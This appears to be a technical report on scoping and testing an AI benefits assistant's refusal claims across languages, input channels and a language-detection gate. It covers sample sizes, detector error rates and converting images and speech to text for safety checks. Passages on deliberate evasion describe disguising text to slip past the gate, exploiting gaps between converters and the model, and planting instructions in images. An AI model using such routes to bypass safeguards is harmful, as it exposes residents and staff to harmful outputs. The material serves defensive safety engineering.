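| Graders | Tested | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fallback | Tested | Tested | Not tested | Tested |

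Only English and Spanish have evidence in every row, so the agency couldn't put French in its scope, even if the provider truthfully advertised that its model was tested in French and the guard model's maker listed French too.

The graders are the easiest row to overlook because they aren't part of the product. Cartagena and Teixeira identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so their method would need Spanish phrases to detect refusals in Spanish. The Forum wants developers to validate any model used as a grader separately for each language and cultural context. Without that validation, a French test that finds no harmful answers may mean only that the grader missed them.

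The fallback belongs in the overlap because people inside the scope need it too. A gate will sometimes turn away a resident who wrote in good Spanish, and the caseworker who takes over must be able to read it. For residents outside the scope, the fallback has to cover more languages than the model does, so caseworkers who read Haitian Creole are valuable even though they can't bring the language into the assistant's scope.

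The agency should compare whole combinations of language, script and channel. If it tested typed English, typed Spanish and photographs of English letters, its separate lists would be "English, Spanish" and "text, images". Pairing every language with every channel on those lists would add photographs of Spanish letters, which nobody tested.

A developer can legitimately relax this strict rule by changing the argument. If the model alone refuses reliably enough in French, the safety case can leave the guard model out of its argument for French. Human graders can replace unvalidated software. But the overlap is only an upper limit, and the system may be unsafe inside it, because components that pass their own tests can still fail together. For example, the guard model may have learned from short requests, while the assistant sends it whole conversations. The agency therefore also needs tests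 of the finished product.

### A scope statement for the benefits assistant

Applied to the running example, with invented test results, the fields and the rule give the following statement.

*Claim.* The assistant complies with fewer than 1 per cent of the harmful requests that residents type in English or Spanish. The claim applies separately to each language and to each of four kinds of request: claiming benefits in another person's name, obtaining another resident's personal details, forging documents, and threatening staff.

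*Context.*

- Languages and varieties: `en-US` and `es-US`, with each conversation in one language throughout. A Spanish message may include the English names of benefit programmes.
- Script and spelling: Latin script, with or without Spanish accents.
- Text encoding: ordinary characters, converted to one standard form. Base64 and similar disguises are out of scope.
- Input channel: typing in the website's chat box. Speech, images and files are out of scope.
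- Retrieved documents and tool results: the agency's leaflets in English and Spanish.
- Output channel: written answers in the language of the question. The only tool the assistant can call is the leaflet search.
- Everything else, including Haitian Creole and messages that mix languages, goes to a caseworker.

*Assumptions.*

- The test prompts resemble the harmful requests that people will really send.
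- The graders recognise a harmful answer equally well in both languages.
- The gate detects out-of-scope messages often enough to keep the remaining risk acceptable.
- The provider doesn't change the model or the guard model without telling the agency.

*Evidence.*

- 2,400 different prompts, 300 for each language and kind of request, with no failures. Native speakers wrote the prompts, including the Spanish ones.
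- A check of the graders against human reviewers in each language.
- A trial of the handover to caseworkers in English, Spanish and Haitian Creole.
- Tests of the gate: not yet done. The agency can't rely on the claim until it has them.

A reviewer can see from the last entry that the gate was untested, which the original claim, "the assistant refuses harmful requests", would not have revealed. Buhl and colleagues want developers to explain in the evidence how they produced and verified each result, so that reviewers can repeat some of the tests. The agency would therefore attach the prompts, the grading instructions and the exact versions of the model and the guard model.

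The statement should also exist as a file that software can read. Skoglund and colleagues designed their vehicle template so that a test tool could check whether a planned test falls inside the domain, and they recommend recording the reason and the approval for every change. If the agency did the same, an engineer who switched on voice input would have to edit the input field. That edit could block the release until someone supplied evidence for speech.

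### What the evidence costs

The 300 prompts per combination come from a short calculation. Let *p* be the true rate at which the assistant wrongly complies with one kind of request in one language. The chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

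For 300 tests with no failures, the bound is 0.99 per cent. An assistant that failed 1 per cent of the time would have slightly less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests. It is one-sided, which suits a safety claim because a lower failure rate is not a concern. Researchers often report two-sided exact intervals, which would put the upper end at 1.2 per cent for the same tests.

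The 1 per cent figure also requires that no test fails. One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and the agency would need 473 tests with only one failure to bring it back to 1 per cent. The agency should fix the number of tests in advance, because the formula doesn't hold if a team keeps testing until the result looks good.

The number of tests grows quickly with the scope. Suppose the agency wants to cover five languages, three input channels and the same four kinds of harmful request. That makes 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 combinations, or cells, and at 300 tests per cell the agency needs 18,000 tests. Adding tool calls as a second output channel would double the number of cells and tests.

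Even 18,000 tests support a weaker claim than they seem to. Each bound has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and there are 60 of them. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent in every cell, about three cells would still pass all 300 tests by luck, and the chance that at least one did so would be about 95 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident in all 60 bounds together, the agency can divide the permitted 5 per cent among the cells, a method known as the Bonferroni correction:

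*n* = ln(0.05 / 60) / ln(0.99) ≈ 706

That comes to 706 tests per cell and 42,360 in total. The agency's present scope has only eight cells and needs 2,400 tests to bound each cell separately, or 4,040 (505 per cell) to bound all eight jointly. The agency words its claim separately for each language and kind of request, so 2,400 tests are enough, but the claim doesn't guarantee all eight bounds at once.

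Running this many tests costs little. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 in fees for more than 17,000 runs. But those runs reused 84 forbidden requests and a smaller set of permitted ones, which they gave to six models under different instructions and settings, three times each. Repeating a prompt provides less evidence than using a new one, because a model that refuses it once will probably refuse it again. If the agency ran 100 prompts three times each, and results for the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 300 tests would be worth about 150 independent ones and the bound would be 2 per cent. Most of the cost is therefore in writing distinct prompts and grading the answers. At two minutes per answer, human grading alone would take 600 hours for 18,000 tests and about 1,400 hours for 42,360.

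The calculation also assumes that the graders catch every failure. If they miss half of the harmful answers in one language, 300 tests with no detected failures support a bound of about 2 per cent instead of 1. The prompts must also be a fair sample of future harmful requests, and the model must not have seen them in training. The Forum considers such leaks likely for translated benchmarks, because the English originals may already be in the training data. Running more tests doesn't correct an unrepresentative sample. The bound also covers only the average failure rate, and a persistent attacker can succeed more often than that.

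Pooling the cells would save money but could hide a high failure rate in one of them. The agency could treat all 60 as one population and run 300 tests, five in each. If none failed, the average failure rate across the cells would have an upper bound of about 1 per cent. But five tests without a failure in a single cell rule out only failure rates above 45 per cent. The assistant could fail almost half the time on requests for forged documents in spoken Haitian Creole, for example, and that cell would add less than one percentage point to the average.

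A compromise is to pool only cells that are likely to behave alike. If the agency combined the four kinds of request within each language and channel, it would have 15 groups and need 4,500 tests. Each kind of request would get 75 tests in each group, enough for its own bound of about 4 per cent. A developer could also accept that looser bound for languages in the Forum's middle tier, as long as it states the figure in the scope statement.

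Cartagena and Teixeira's results show the risk of assuming that cells are alike. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 80 per cent of runs overall, but in 98 per cent of runs involving employment records and 49 per cent of those involving computer infrastructure. The Forum likewise advises against relying on a single aggregate score. The agency should first run a small pilot in every cell, then pool the cells with similar results. It should give the weakest cells their own full set of tests or leave them out of the scope.

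## Detecting the language of an input

The agency's claim about typed English and Spanish depends on tests of the gate, which its scope statement lists as "not yet done". The gate must classify every message as either in one of those two languages or out of scope. A false acceptance passes an out-of-scope message, such as one in Haitian Creole, to the assistant, which weakens the safety argument. A false rejection sends an ordinary English or Spanish message to a caseworker, which makes the product slower and more expensive to run.

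Both error rates depend mainly on language identification (LID), the automatic labelling of text by language. Researchers built much of today's LID software to sort web pages into training data for language models, so they have tested it far more for that purpose than for screening messages to a chatbot.

### How a detector turns letters into a label

Many detectors use fastText, an open-source text classifier. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, set out its calculation. The detector breaks each word into n-grams, or short runs of letters, so the Spanish word "carta" yields pieces such as "car", "art" and "rta". During training, every n-gram acquires a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the languages in which it tends to occur. The detector adds up the vectors of a word's n-grams, includes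 a vector for the whole word if the word is common, and averages the results over the *T* words of the message:

**e** = (**e**₁ + **e**₂ + … + **e**_T) / *T*

Each language ℓ has a vector **b**_ℓ of its own. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score, *z*_ℓ = **b**_ℓ · **e**, which is high when the message's letter patterns resemble that language. A function called softmax then turns the scores for all *L* languages into probabilities:

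P(ℓ) = exp(*z*_ℓ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*_L)]

The detector outputs the language with the highest probability. The method is fast and can handle unfamiliar words because it recognises their pieces. But averaging discards the position of each word, so the result doesn't show which part of a message is in which language.

### Why an unknown language gets a known label

A language detector's softmax probabilities always add up to 1 across the languages on its list, so it can't assign any probability to "none of these". *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) calls this task closed-set identification, since the answer must come from a fixed list.

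Suppose a detector can identify only English, Spanish and French, and a resident writes "Mwen resevwa yon lèt", Haitian Creole for "I received a letter". If the scores are 1 for English, 2 for Spanish and 5 for French (invented numbers), softmax gives French a probability of 94 per cent. Lowering all three scores by 10 would give the same probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The 94 per cent therefore means that French fits much better than English or Spanish, though it may still fit badly.

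*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a large collection of multilingual web text, uses the term "out-of-model cousin" for cases where a detector labels an unsupported language as a related one that it supports. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) report an example in *OpenLID-v3*. The previous version of their detector, OpenLID, supported Serbian only in Cyrillic script. When people inspected web text that it had labelled Bosnian, half was Serbian in Latin script. Detectors also apply some labels to computer code, garbled characters and text in assorted other languages, which Fedorova and colleagues call the "trash bin" phenomenon. Meister and colleagues found a similar pattern in a detector of a different design. Almost a third of its wrong labels were for a group of languages that made up less than 4 per cent of the test. Most of these languages had little training data.

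When a gate accepts only a few languages, mistaking one language for a related one is often harmless. The agency excludes both French and Haitian Creole, so a Haitian Creole message labelled French still goes to a caseworker. But if the detector covered only English and Spanish, the same scores would give Spanish 73 per cent, and a gate that required 60 per cent would accept the message. An agency with two languages in scope therefore needs a detector that covers many more.

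Researchers have also built open-set detectors, which can reject a text as belonging to no known language. *Open-Set Language Identification* (2017) trained a separate model for each of ten languages, using only text in that language. The models almost never accepted text in another language and recognised 98 per cent of text in their own. That is close to what a gate needs, but ten languages are a small test. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) reports that many text classifiers still assume every input belongs to a known class, and *Modernizing Open-Set Speech Language Identification* (2022) reports the same of most spoken-language detectors. Fedorova and colleagues used a simpler method: they added a "not-a-language" label to OpenLID and discarded labels with a probability below 0.5. The extra label catches code and garbled text, but an unknown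 human language can still get a known label with a high probability.

### A gate in six steps

A gate built around such a detector could work as follows:

1. *Normalise the text.* Make a copy of the message for detection, convert equivalent characters to one form, and remove surplus spaces, digits and web addresses. If this removes much of the message, treat the message as unplaced, because the model will still read what the detector did not.
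2. *Check the script.* Send messages in Arabic, Chinese or other non-Latin letters to the fallback. Treat words that combine letters from several scripts as unplaced.
3. *Split the message into spans*, such as sentences or overlapping stretches of text. First mask the English programme names that the agency's scope allows in Spanish messages.
4. *Label each span* with a detector that knows many languages, and record the probability.
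5. *Compare each probability with a threshold.* A span below it has no reliable label.
6. *Accept, ask or fall back.* Accept the message if every span is reliably English or every span is reliably Spanish. Fall back if any span is reliably in another language, or if the message mixes the two. Otherwise, ask the resident which language they are using.

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell et al., 2026) used a similar first step when comparing detectors. It lowercased text and removed digits, punctuation and extra spaces, which made the detectors more robust to non-standard input. For the spans, a working example is *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025), which ran fastText on overlapping 100-character windows and kept every label with a probability above 0.6.

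The half-Spanish question "Recibí una carta about my food stamps, ¿qué hago?" has 49 characters, so it fits inside one such window and may get a single label. If that label is Spanish with a high probability, the gate accepts a message that the scope excludes. Shorter windows would separate the languages better but would give the detector less text to work with.

### Accuracy on clean and informal text

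Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision (how often a label is right when the detector uses it) with recall (how much of a language's text gets the right label). They average this score across languages, so a language with few speakers counts as much as Spanish.

*DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight detectors on five kinds of text. ConLID, a recent detector that covers about 2,000 languages and was designed to handle unfamiliar kinds of text, scored 94.1 on professionally translated sentences but only 59.2 on tweets. The best score on tweets was 77.4, by langid.py, a much older and simpler program. Even on tweets in two languages from resource class 5, the class that includes English and Spanish, the detectors scored between 31 and 79. Spelling, slang and length can therefore cause errors even in languages with plenty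 of data.

Coverage also has a large effect. LangDetect, another older program, scored 41.9 on all the languages in the five collections, but 91.3 on those it supports. The higher score applies only when every input is in a supported language, and the agency needs a gate because residents also write in unsupported ones.

Web text is also difficult. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues asked speakers of many languages to label lines from web pages, and obtained 373,230 lines in 109 languages. They tested eight detectors on these lines and on five older collections. On the new lines, GlotLID, which covers about 2,000 languages, scored 60.4 overall and 68.6 on the languages it supports. Google's older CLD2 scored 79.3, but on only 68 languages. No detector scored above 75 on all six collections, even with unsupported languages excluded.

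The detectors may still be less accurate than those results suggest. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing detectors to find candidate text for each language, so they were likely to miss text that the detectors fail to recognise. They also removed lines of fewer than ten characters. The remaining lines averaged 215 characters, and a resident's chat reply is often much shorter than that.

An average F1 score is also not well suited to evaluating a gate. It penalises a detector for confusing Haitian Creole with French, although the gate would reject both. A good average can also hide serious errors on the one excluded language that many residents speak. A more relevant measure is the false positive rate for a label, such as the share of non-English text that a detector labels English. GlotLID's rate averaged 0.1 per cent over 76 widely supported languages in Ortiz Suarez and colleagues'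 combined tests. That figure is an average over labels, and the rate for English could be higher than most because people mix English words into many other languages.

The agency therefore needs to test detectors on its own residents' languages, and even a small test can be informative. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) tested three detectors on 200 pieces of text, including 40 in Somali. The standard fastText detector recognised three of the 40. GlotLID missed 11, labelling them as unrelated African languages, and LangDetect had the highest F1 score for Somali. With only 40 examples, the difference between LangDetect and GlotLID could be due to chance, but fastText's failure is too large for that. An agency that found such a failure could then check whether the detector mislabels Somali text as English or Spanish.

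### Related languages and unfamiliar spelling

Some sentences are correct in more than one language, so they have no single right label. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) collected 642 short sentences that annotators judged correct in both Spanish and Catalan. The four detectors it tested always gave exactly one label, which was Spanish for between 55 and 81 per cent of these sentences, depending on the detector. OpenLID labelled only 1 per cent Catalan. The agency can reasonably accept one such sentence as Spanish, but there is a risk that the writer is a Catalan speaker whose next message may not be valid Spanish.

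Romanised text causes a different problem. Three of Tichý and Libovický's detectors scored zero on text that the researchers had converted from Cyrillic to Latin letters. These detectors never gave the right label, but whether a gate would fail depends on which wrong labels they gave. The agency's gate would still turn away romanised Russian labelled as Polish, but it would let in the same text labelled as English. Results for a gate should therefore report which wrong labels the detector gave.

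*Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for Indian languages on which the best earlier systems identified the language correctly almost 99 per cent of the time in the usual scripts, but only about 80 per cent of the time in Latin letters. People spell romanised words in many ways, but the earlier training data used one spelling for each word. Training detectors on varied spellings raised the F1 score from an earlier best of 74.7 to 85.4, and adding romanised text from the web raised it to 88.2.

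Their work also reports that an earlier detector scored 80.4 per cent on text romanised by people, but 96.0 per cent on text that software had romanised in the same way as its training data. An agency that tests its gate on messages romanised by software could get a similarly inflated result.

### Mixed-language messages

Detectors do worst on code-mixing, which the benefits assistant's scope excludes. Ojo and colleagues tested detectors on sentences that mixed two languages, using ten language pairs, and checked whether each detector's two most probable labels matched both languages. The best result was 16.0 per cent, for OpenLID on Basque and Spanish, and most results were close to zero. The detectors often found one of the languages, usually the dominant one. The ten pairs reported did not include English with Spanish.

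Taking the two most probable labels is a poor way to detect language mixing, since it yields two languages even for a sentence that contains one. MaskLID instead labels the whole sentence, removes the words that could plausibly belong to that language, and labels what is left if enough text remains. Radoła and colleagues found that MaskLID depends heavily on scores for single words, which are unreliable. In a sample of clean text, GlotLID gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for a sentence but 0.31 for a single word.

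They trained a new detector, LiteLID-v2, on isolated words as well as sentences, and replaced the word-by-word removal with an optimisation. The optimisation assigns each word to at most one language to maximise the total score. It can also apply a penalty for each language it uses, which makes it less likely to find a second language in an ordinary sentence. On test data covering eight language pairs, including English and Spanish, the methods identified exactly the right set of languages in the following shares of sentences.

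| Method | Mixed sentences | Single-language sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GlotLID, most probable label | 0% | 97% |
| GlotLID, two most probable labels | 20% | 0% |
| GlotLID with MaskLID | 30% | 76% |
| LiteLID-v2 with MaskLID | 39% | 94% |
| LiteLID-v2 with optimisation, balanced settings | 54% | 88% |
| LiteLID-v2 with optimisation, tuned for mixed text | 67% | 4% |

With the settings in the last row, the detector caught the most mixed text, but it did so by labeling nearly every sentence as containing two languages. A gate that used those settings would turn away almost everyone, so a developer should never quote a detection rate for mixed text on its own.

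A gate's task is easier than this test, because the gate only needs to detect that a message is not wholly in one accepted language. Software that labels a Spanish and English message as Spanish and Portuguese fails the test, but the gate's decision is still correct. But the balanced settings missed many mixtures by reporting only one language, and they gave the wrong set of languages for 12 per cent of single-language sentences. The test also left out sentences shorter than 20 characters. Speed is less of an obstacle, because the balanced version took about 25 seconds for 80 sentences on a desktop computer. That is about a third of a second each, which is slow for sorting the web but tolerable in a chat.

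### Large language models as detectors

The agency could instead ask a large language model to name the language. Meister and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT scored close to zero on more than half of 670 languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested more recent models on about 15,000 samples. GPT-5 came close to GlotLID on 76 widely supported languages, with an F1 score of 91.8 against GlotLID's 93.5. It fell further behind on African languages (66.6 against 90.6) and on a set of 1,351 languages (70.3 against 90.0).

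The wider comparison probably favours GlotLID, because its training data and the test data both draw on Bible text in many of the smaller languages. The prompts were also simple and untuned, and OpenAI has released newer models since. The results are therefore weak evidence about what a current model could do.

They also asked the models to name a language, while a gate could ask a narrower question, such as whether any part of a message is in a language other than English or Spanish. A large model may well be better at that than fastText. But it costs more per message, and it may follow instructions placed in the text to influence its answer, which a fastText classifier can't do. The agency would have to measure the model's false acceptances and false rejections, as with any other detector.

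### How rare languages affect the error counts

Even a gate with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose residents send the assistant one million messages, of which 2 per cent are out of scope. The gate catches 90 per cent of those, so its false acceptance rate is 10 per cent, and it wrongly rejects 1 per cent of in-scope messages.

| | Out of scope | In scope |
|---|---|---|
| Gate turns the message away | 18,000 | 9,800 |
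| Gate accepts the message | 2,000 | 970,200 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 |

Of the 27,800 messages that the gate turns away, 18,000 are really out of scope, a precision of about 65 per cent. Now suppose that only 0.1 per cent of messages are out of scope and the gate is exactly as good as before. It catches 900, misses 100 and turns away 9,990 by mistake, and its precision falls to about 8 per cent. In general, if π is the share of messages that are out of scope, *c* the share of those that the gate catches, and *r* the false rejection rate, then

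precision = π*c* / [π*c* + (1 − π)*r*]

As π gets smaller, the false rejections outnumber the correct ones.

Fedorova and colleagues describe a case from Caswell and colleagues (2020) in which a detector with a median F1 score of 98 per cent on benchmark data was used to collect web text in many languages. People who checked the collected text found a median precision of 5 per cent. The benchmark held similar amounts of text in each language, unlike the web. Fedorova and colleagues therefore recommend comparing detectors by recall and false positive rate, since neither depends on how common each language is.

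The agency has to track precision and the false acceptance rate for different reasons. Precision matters for the caseworkers. At 8 per cent, eleven of every twelve messages sent to them would be in English or Spanish, and they might reasonably ask an engineer to switch the gate off. The safety argument depends on the false acceptance rate, which is 10 per cent in both cases. Unadjusted counts of rejected messages would exaggerate how many residents write in other languages.

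### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold for English and Spanish reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections. The table continues the example with invented error rates and one million messages, 2 per cent of which are out of scope.

| Threshold | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Out-of-scope messages accepted | In-scope messages turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
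| 0.50 | 25% | 0.2% | 5,000 | 1,960 |
| 0.80 | 10% | 1% | 2,000 | 9,800 |
| 0.95 | 4% | 5% | 800 | 49,000 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 prevents 3,000 false acceptances but adds 7,840 false rejections, fewer than three for each false acceptance prevented. Raising it to 0.95 prevents another 1,200 but adds 39,200 more false rejections, or about 33 for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to a resident who is falsely rejected. If they only have to tap a button to confirm that they are writing in Spanish, 33 may be acceptable. If they have to wait two days for a caseworker, it probably isn't.

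A threshold that suits one detector may not suit another. Fedorova and colleagues found that a cut-off of 0.5 slightly improved OpenLID-v3's results, while GlotLID did slightly better without one. Meister and colleagues set a separate limit for each language in the group that had received a disproportionate share of their detector's wrong labels. They used the margin between the top two languages' scores, and set the limit so that a chosen small percentage of the language's own training examples fell below it. The agency could adapt this by collecting real Spanish messages and setting the limit so that 1 per cent of them fall below it. This would directly set the false rejection rate for Spanish, and the agency could do the same for English. It would still need out-of-scope messages to measure how the limit affects false acceptances.

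The sample of Spanish messages has to include the ways people actually write. Benton and colleagues note that filtering by confidence removes more of the text that is hard to identify, such as romanised languages. A threshold based on edited Spanish would similarly reject more messages from people who leave out accents or use regional words.

Another option is to accept a message only when two detectors agree. Fedorova and colleagues tried this with GlotLID and OpenLID-v3 on three regional languages of Italy. Precision rose to 98.5 per cent, from 97.6 for the better detector alone, but recall fell from about 75 to 69 per cent. On a set of Twitter accounts in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, the two detectors never agreed, so the combination did not identify the language of any account. English and Spanish are much easier to tell apart than those three, but the agency should check how often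 two detectors agree on its own messages before requiring agreement.

### Short messages and whole conversations

Many chat messages contain too little text for any detector to identify their language. "No" is both English and Spanish, and a surname or case number doesn't belong to any particular language. Fedorova and colleagues traced errors in Scandinavian web text to names, dates and foreign words. Training can help somewhat with short text. Radoła and colleagues' detector, which was trained on single words, beat GlotLID by 14 F1 points on text of six to ten characters.

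For a chat product, the rest of the conversation is usually better evidence. If a resident has written three clear Spanish messages and then types "ok", the gate can treat the fourth as Spanish. Weak evidence also accumulates. If one short message favours Spanish over Portuguese by 3 to 1, three such messages favour it by 27 to 1, provided the evidence from each is independent.

The same averaging can conceal a change of language. If the gate joined a long Spanish conversation to a short final message in Haitian Creole, the combined text would still look Spanish. The gate should therefore use the conversation only to label messages that are unclear by themselves, and never to override a reliable out-of-scope label. It also needs to check several recent fragments joined together, because the model processes them as one conversation even if each is too short to label.

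If the language of an input is still in doubt, the product can prompt the resident to choose one. A language menu at the start of the chat would reduce the number of doubtful cases and take an honest resident almost no effort. But the choice only suggests which language the resident prefers, so the gate still has to check what they type.

### Deliberate evasion

These error rates all apply to people who want the assistant to understand them. Someone trying to get past the gate can alter their text until the detector gives it an acceptable label, while keeping it readable to the model. Tichý and Libovický tested detectors on English text disguised in several ways. The effect varied widely between detectors, but one disguise reduced every detector's F1 score to 0.12 or less.

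The best general defence is to treat text as out of scope when the gate can't identify its language. A disguise then works only if it makes the message look like ordinary English or Spanish, which is harder than making it unrecognisable. Normalisation removes some disguises, and a second detector of a different design may catch others.

None of this produces a rate the agency can rely on against a persistent attacker. Even if each attempt had only a 1 per cent chance of passing the gate, 100 independent attempts would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns from each rejection is likely to do better. The agency can limit repeated attempts and review accounts that the gate often rejects, but it also needs safeguards that work after a message has passed the gate.

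### When a detector can support a safety argument

How good the gate must be depends on what the agency knows about the assistant in the excluded language. Let *a* be the gate's false acceptance rate for Haitian Creole, and *f* the rate at which the assistant complies with harmful Haitian Creole requests that get through. If the two errors are independent, the product complies with a fraction *a* × *f* of all harmful Haitian Creole requests. Since nobody has tested the assistant in Haitian Creole, *f* could be as high as 100 per cent, so the only safe upper bound on the product's failure rate is *a*.

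If the agency wants the same 1 per cent limit for Haitian Creole as for English and Spanish, the gate must accept fewer than 1 per cent of harmful requests in Haitian Creole. The illustrative gate accepts 10 per cent, which is ten times that limit. To support the claim, the agency would need to test 300 varied Haitian Creole requests and find that the gate wrongly accepts none, by the same calculation that gave 300 refusal tests for each kind of request.

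A limited test of the assistant can relax that requirement. If the assistant refused 30 out of 30 harmful requests in Haitian Creole, the upper bound on *f* would be about 10 per cent, and a gate with a false acceptance rate of 10 per cent would be enough. The agency must also use an upper bound for the gate. If the gate accepted 30 of 300 test messages, the measured rate would be 10 per cent, but the upper bound would be about 13 per cent. The agency should also test the gate and the assistant together, because the messages the gate wrongly accepts are not a random sample and the two errors may be related.

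Under these conditions, the safety case can rely on a detector for ordinary messages in a language that it separates well from English and Spanish. Languages in other scripts are the easiest to detect, as long as people write them in those scripts. The published averages don't establish whether detection is reliable enough for Haitian Creole, but a test on a few hundred local messages could. Published detection rates for mixed English and Spanish are so low that the agency would do better to test the assistant on mixed messages and bring them into scope than to depend on a gate to keep them out. The safety case can count the gate as an obstacle to deliberate evasion but should assume that some attackers will get past it.

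## Turning images and speech into text so that text safeguards apply

The gate and the safety classifier process typed text, and the agency's scope statement excludes speech, images and files. Some residents will still want to photograph a letter they don't understand, or speak instead of typing. The simplest way to allow this is to convert the photo or recording to text and run the existing checks on the result. However, conversion loses information, and how much that matters for safety depends on whether the model also receives the original.

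### The two pipelines

A photographed letter could go through five steps:

1. *Prepare the image.* Software rotates it and splits a long file into pages.
2. *Recognise the text.* Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the printed or handwritten marks into characters.
3. *Caption the picture.* Another model describes in a sentence or two what else the image shows.
4. *Check the language* of the recognised text with the text gate.
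5. *Classify.* The safety classifier reads the recognised text, the caption and the resident's typed message together.

In the fourth step, the gate must ignore the caption's language. A captioner usually writes in one language whatever the image contains, so an English caption could make a letter in Haitian Creole look partly English. The gate must also treat the letter and the question separately. The typical user of this feature is probably someone like a Spanish speaker who photographs an English letter and asks about it in Spanish, and a gate that rejected mixed languages would turn that person away.

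Speech takes a similar route:

1. *Find the speech.* A voice detector removes silence and cuts the recording into segments.
2. *Detect the spoken language* from the sound.
3. *Transcribe.* A speech recogniser writes down the words, often with the detected language as a setting.
4. *Check the language* of the transcript with the text gate.
5. *Classify* the transcript.

An error in the second step can go unnoticed because a recogniser set to Spanish tends to output Spanish words whatever the audio contains. A wrong label can therefore produce a fluent Spanish transcript that passes the fourth step. Like text detectors, most spoken-language detectors give every recording a label from a fixed list, so a recording in a language outside the list gets a wrong label.

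Comparing the two language checks catches some of these errors. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how TikTok built a moderation model that processes audio. The team cleaned about a million hours of training audio, partly by checking whether a spoken-language detector's result matched the recogniser's output. The agency could run the same check on each recording and send any mismatches to a caseworker.

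### Checking a copy or replacing the original

A product can convert a photo or recording to text only for the safeguard check and still give the model the original, or it can give the model only the text.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early large product that applied text safeguards to transcripts, although the model took in audio directly. OpenAI transcribed both the user's speech and the model's spoken reply, ran its existing text moderation classifier on the transcripts, and blocked the output for certain high-severity categories. A separate classifier checked the reply's audio for voices OpenAI hadn't approved.

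Transcript checks are harder to time in newer voice products. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes models that listen and respond continuously, without waiting for the user's turn to end. A transcript check on such a model has to either judge unfinished sentences or delay the reply.

In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested ECSO, a method that can replace an image with a caption. The model first answers from the image and the user's question, then judges whether its answer is harmful. If it finds no harm, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the model writes a caption relevant to the question and answers again from the question and caption alone, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

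Gou and colleagues' reason for removing the image came from an experiment with VLSafe, an existing set of 1,110 harmful questions, each paired with a harmless picture that wasn't needed to answer it. Four of the five models they tested gave a harmless answer only about a fifth of the time when the picture was attached, but all five did so almost every time when it was removed. This suggests that a picture can weaken a model's refusals even when it adds nothing to the request.

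On a harder set, which put the harmful phrase inside the image, ECSO raised one model's share of harmless answers by an average of 37.6 percentage points, to 86.4 per cent. The gain ranged from 6 points for pornography to 67 for illegal activity. Some of the gain probably came from the added instruction, since the same model scored only 81.9 per cent on plain text versions of the questions. Gou and colleagues left out five of the benchmark's 13 kinds of request because language models did badly on those even without images, and converting an image to text can't supply a safeguard that the model lacks in text. The models were small and are now old, so the percentages don't apply to current products.

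The effect of a conversion error depends on which design the product uses. Suppose a transcript drops the one word that makes a request harmful. If the classifier checks the transcript but the model receives the original audio, the classifier misses the word while the model still receives it and may act on it. If the transcript replaces the audio, neither receives the word, and the likely result is a useless or wrong answer. A wrong answer can still do harm, since a resident who acts on a misread deadline could lose a benefit.

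If a product checks a text copy of an image or recording but gives the model the original, an attacker will look for content that the model understands and the converter doesn't. Giving the model only the text closes that gap but leaves others. For example, text inside an image can carry instructions meant for the captioner or the model, so the product should pass that text on as the contents of a document, never as the user's own request.

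### What the text leaves out

Converting the agency's own letters to text mainly loses their layout. If a form has boxes for "approved" and "denied", text recognition will return both words but may miss the tick. Amounts in a table can end up beside the wrong months.

Transcribing speech removes its tone, so a transcript may not show whether "I'll come down to your office tomorrow" is a plan or a threat. Threatening staff is one of the four kinds of request that the agency's safety claim covers. Ye and colleagues describe how a transcript can omit evidence of a violation, and can also preserve an alarming word that the original sound and picture would have shown to be innocent.

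A transcript of the words misses some risks in audio. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) lists gunfire, screams, cloned voices, and sexual content in a child's voice. Detecting the last requires one detector for the words, another for the voice, and a rule to combine their results.

Images and text can also be harmless separately but harmful together. A resident may have good reason to upload an identity card, and "How do I make one like this?" is harmless when asked about most objects, but the two together may be a request for help with forgery. A classifier that checks the image's caption and the question separately may pass both. Checking them together helps only if the caption mentions the card, which is why ECSO gives the captioner the user's question.

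### How the errors multiply

A text classifier's measured performance is an upper limit for a converted channel in most cases, because the classifier can act only on what survives conversion. Let *k* be the share of harmful inputs whose telling words or details survive, and *c* the share of those that the classifier catches. If the classifier catches nothing once the cue has gone, then

recall = *k* × *c*

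As an illustration, if the transcript keeps the cue 95 per cent of the time and the classifier catches 90 per cent of those cases, recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 per cent. If the transcript keeps the cue only 60 per cent of the time, recall falls to 54 per cent, so the check misses 46 of every hundred harmful requests instead of about 14, even with the same classifier.

Recall falls further when a harmful request depends on several words. If it depends on three, and each is independently transcribed correctly 95 per cent of the time, all three will be correct in about 86 per cent of recordings, and recall drops to 77 per cent. Text recognition has the same problem with letters. If its errors are independent, a system that reads each character correctly 98 per cent of the time will read an eight-letter word correctly only about 85 per cent of the time.

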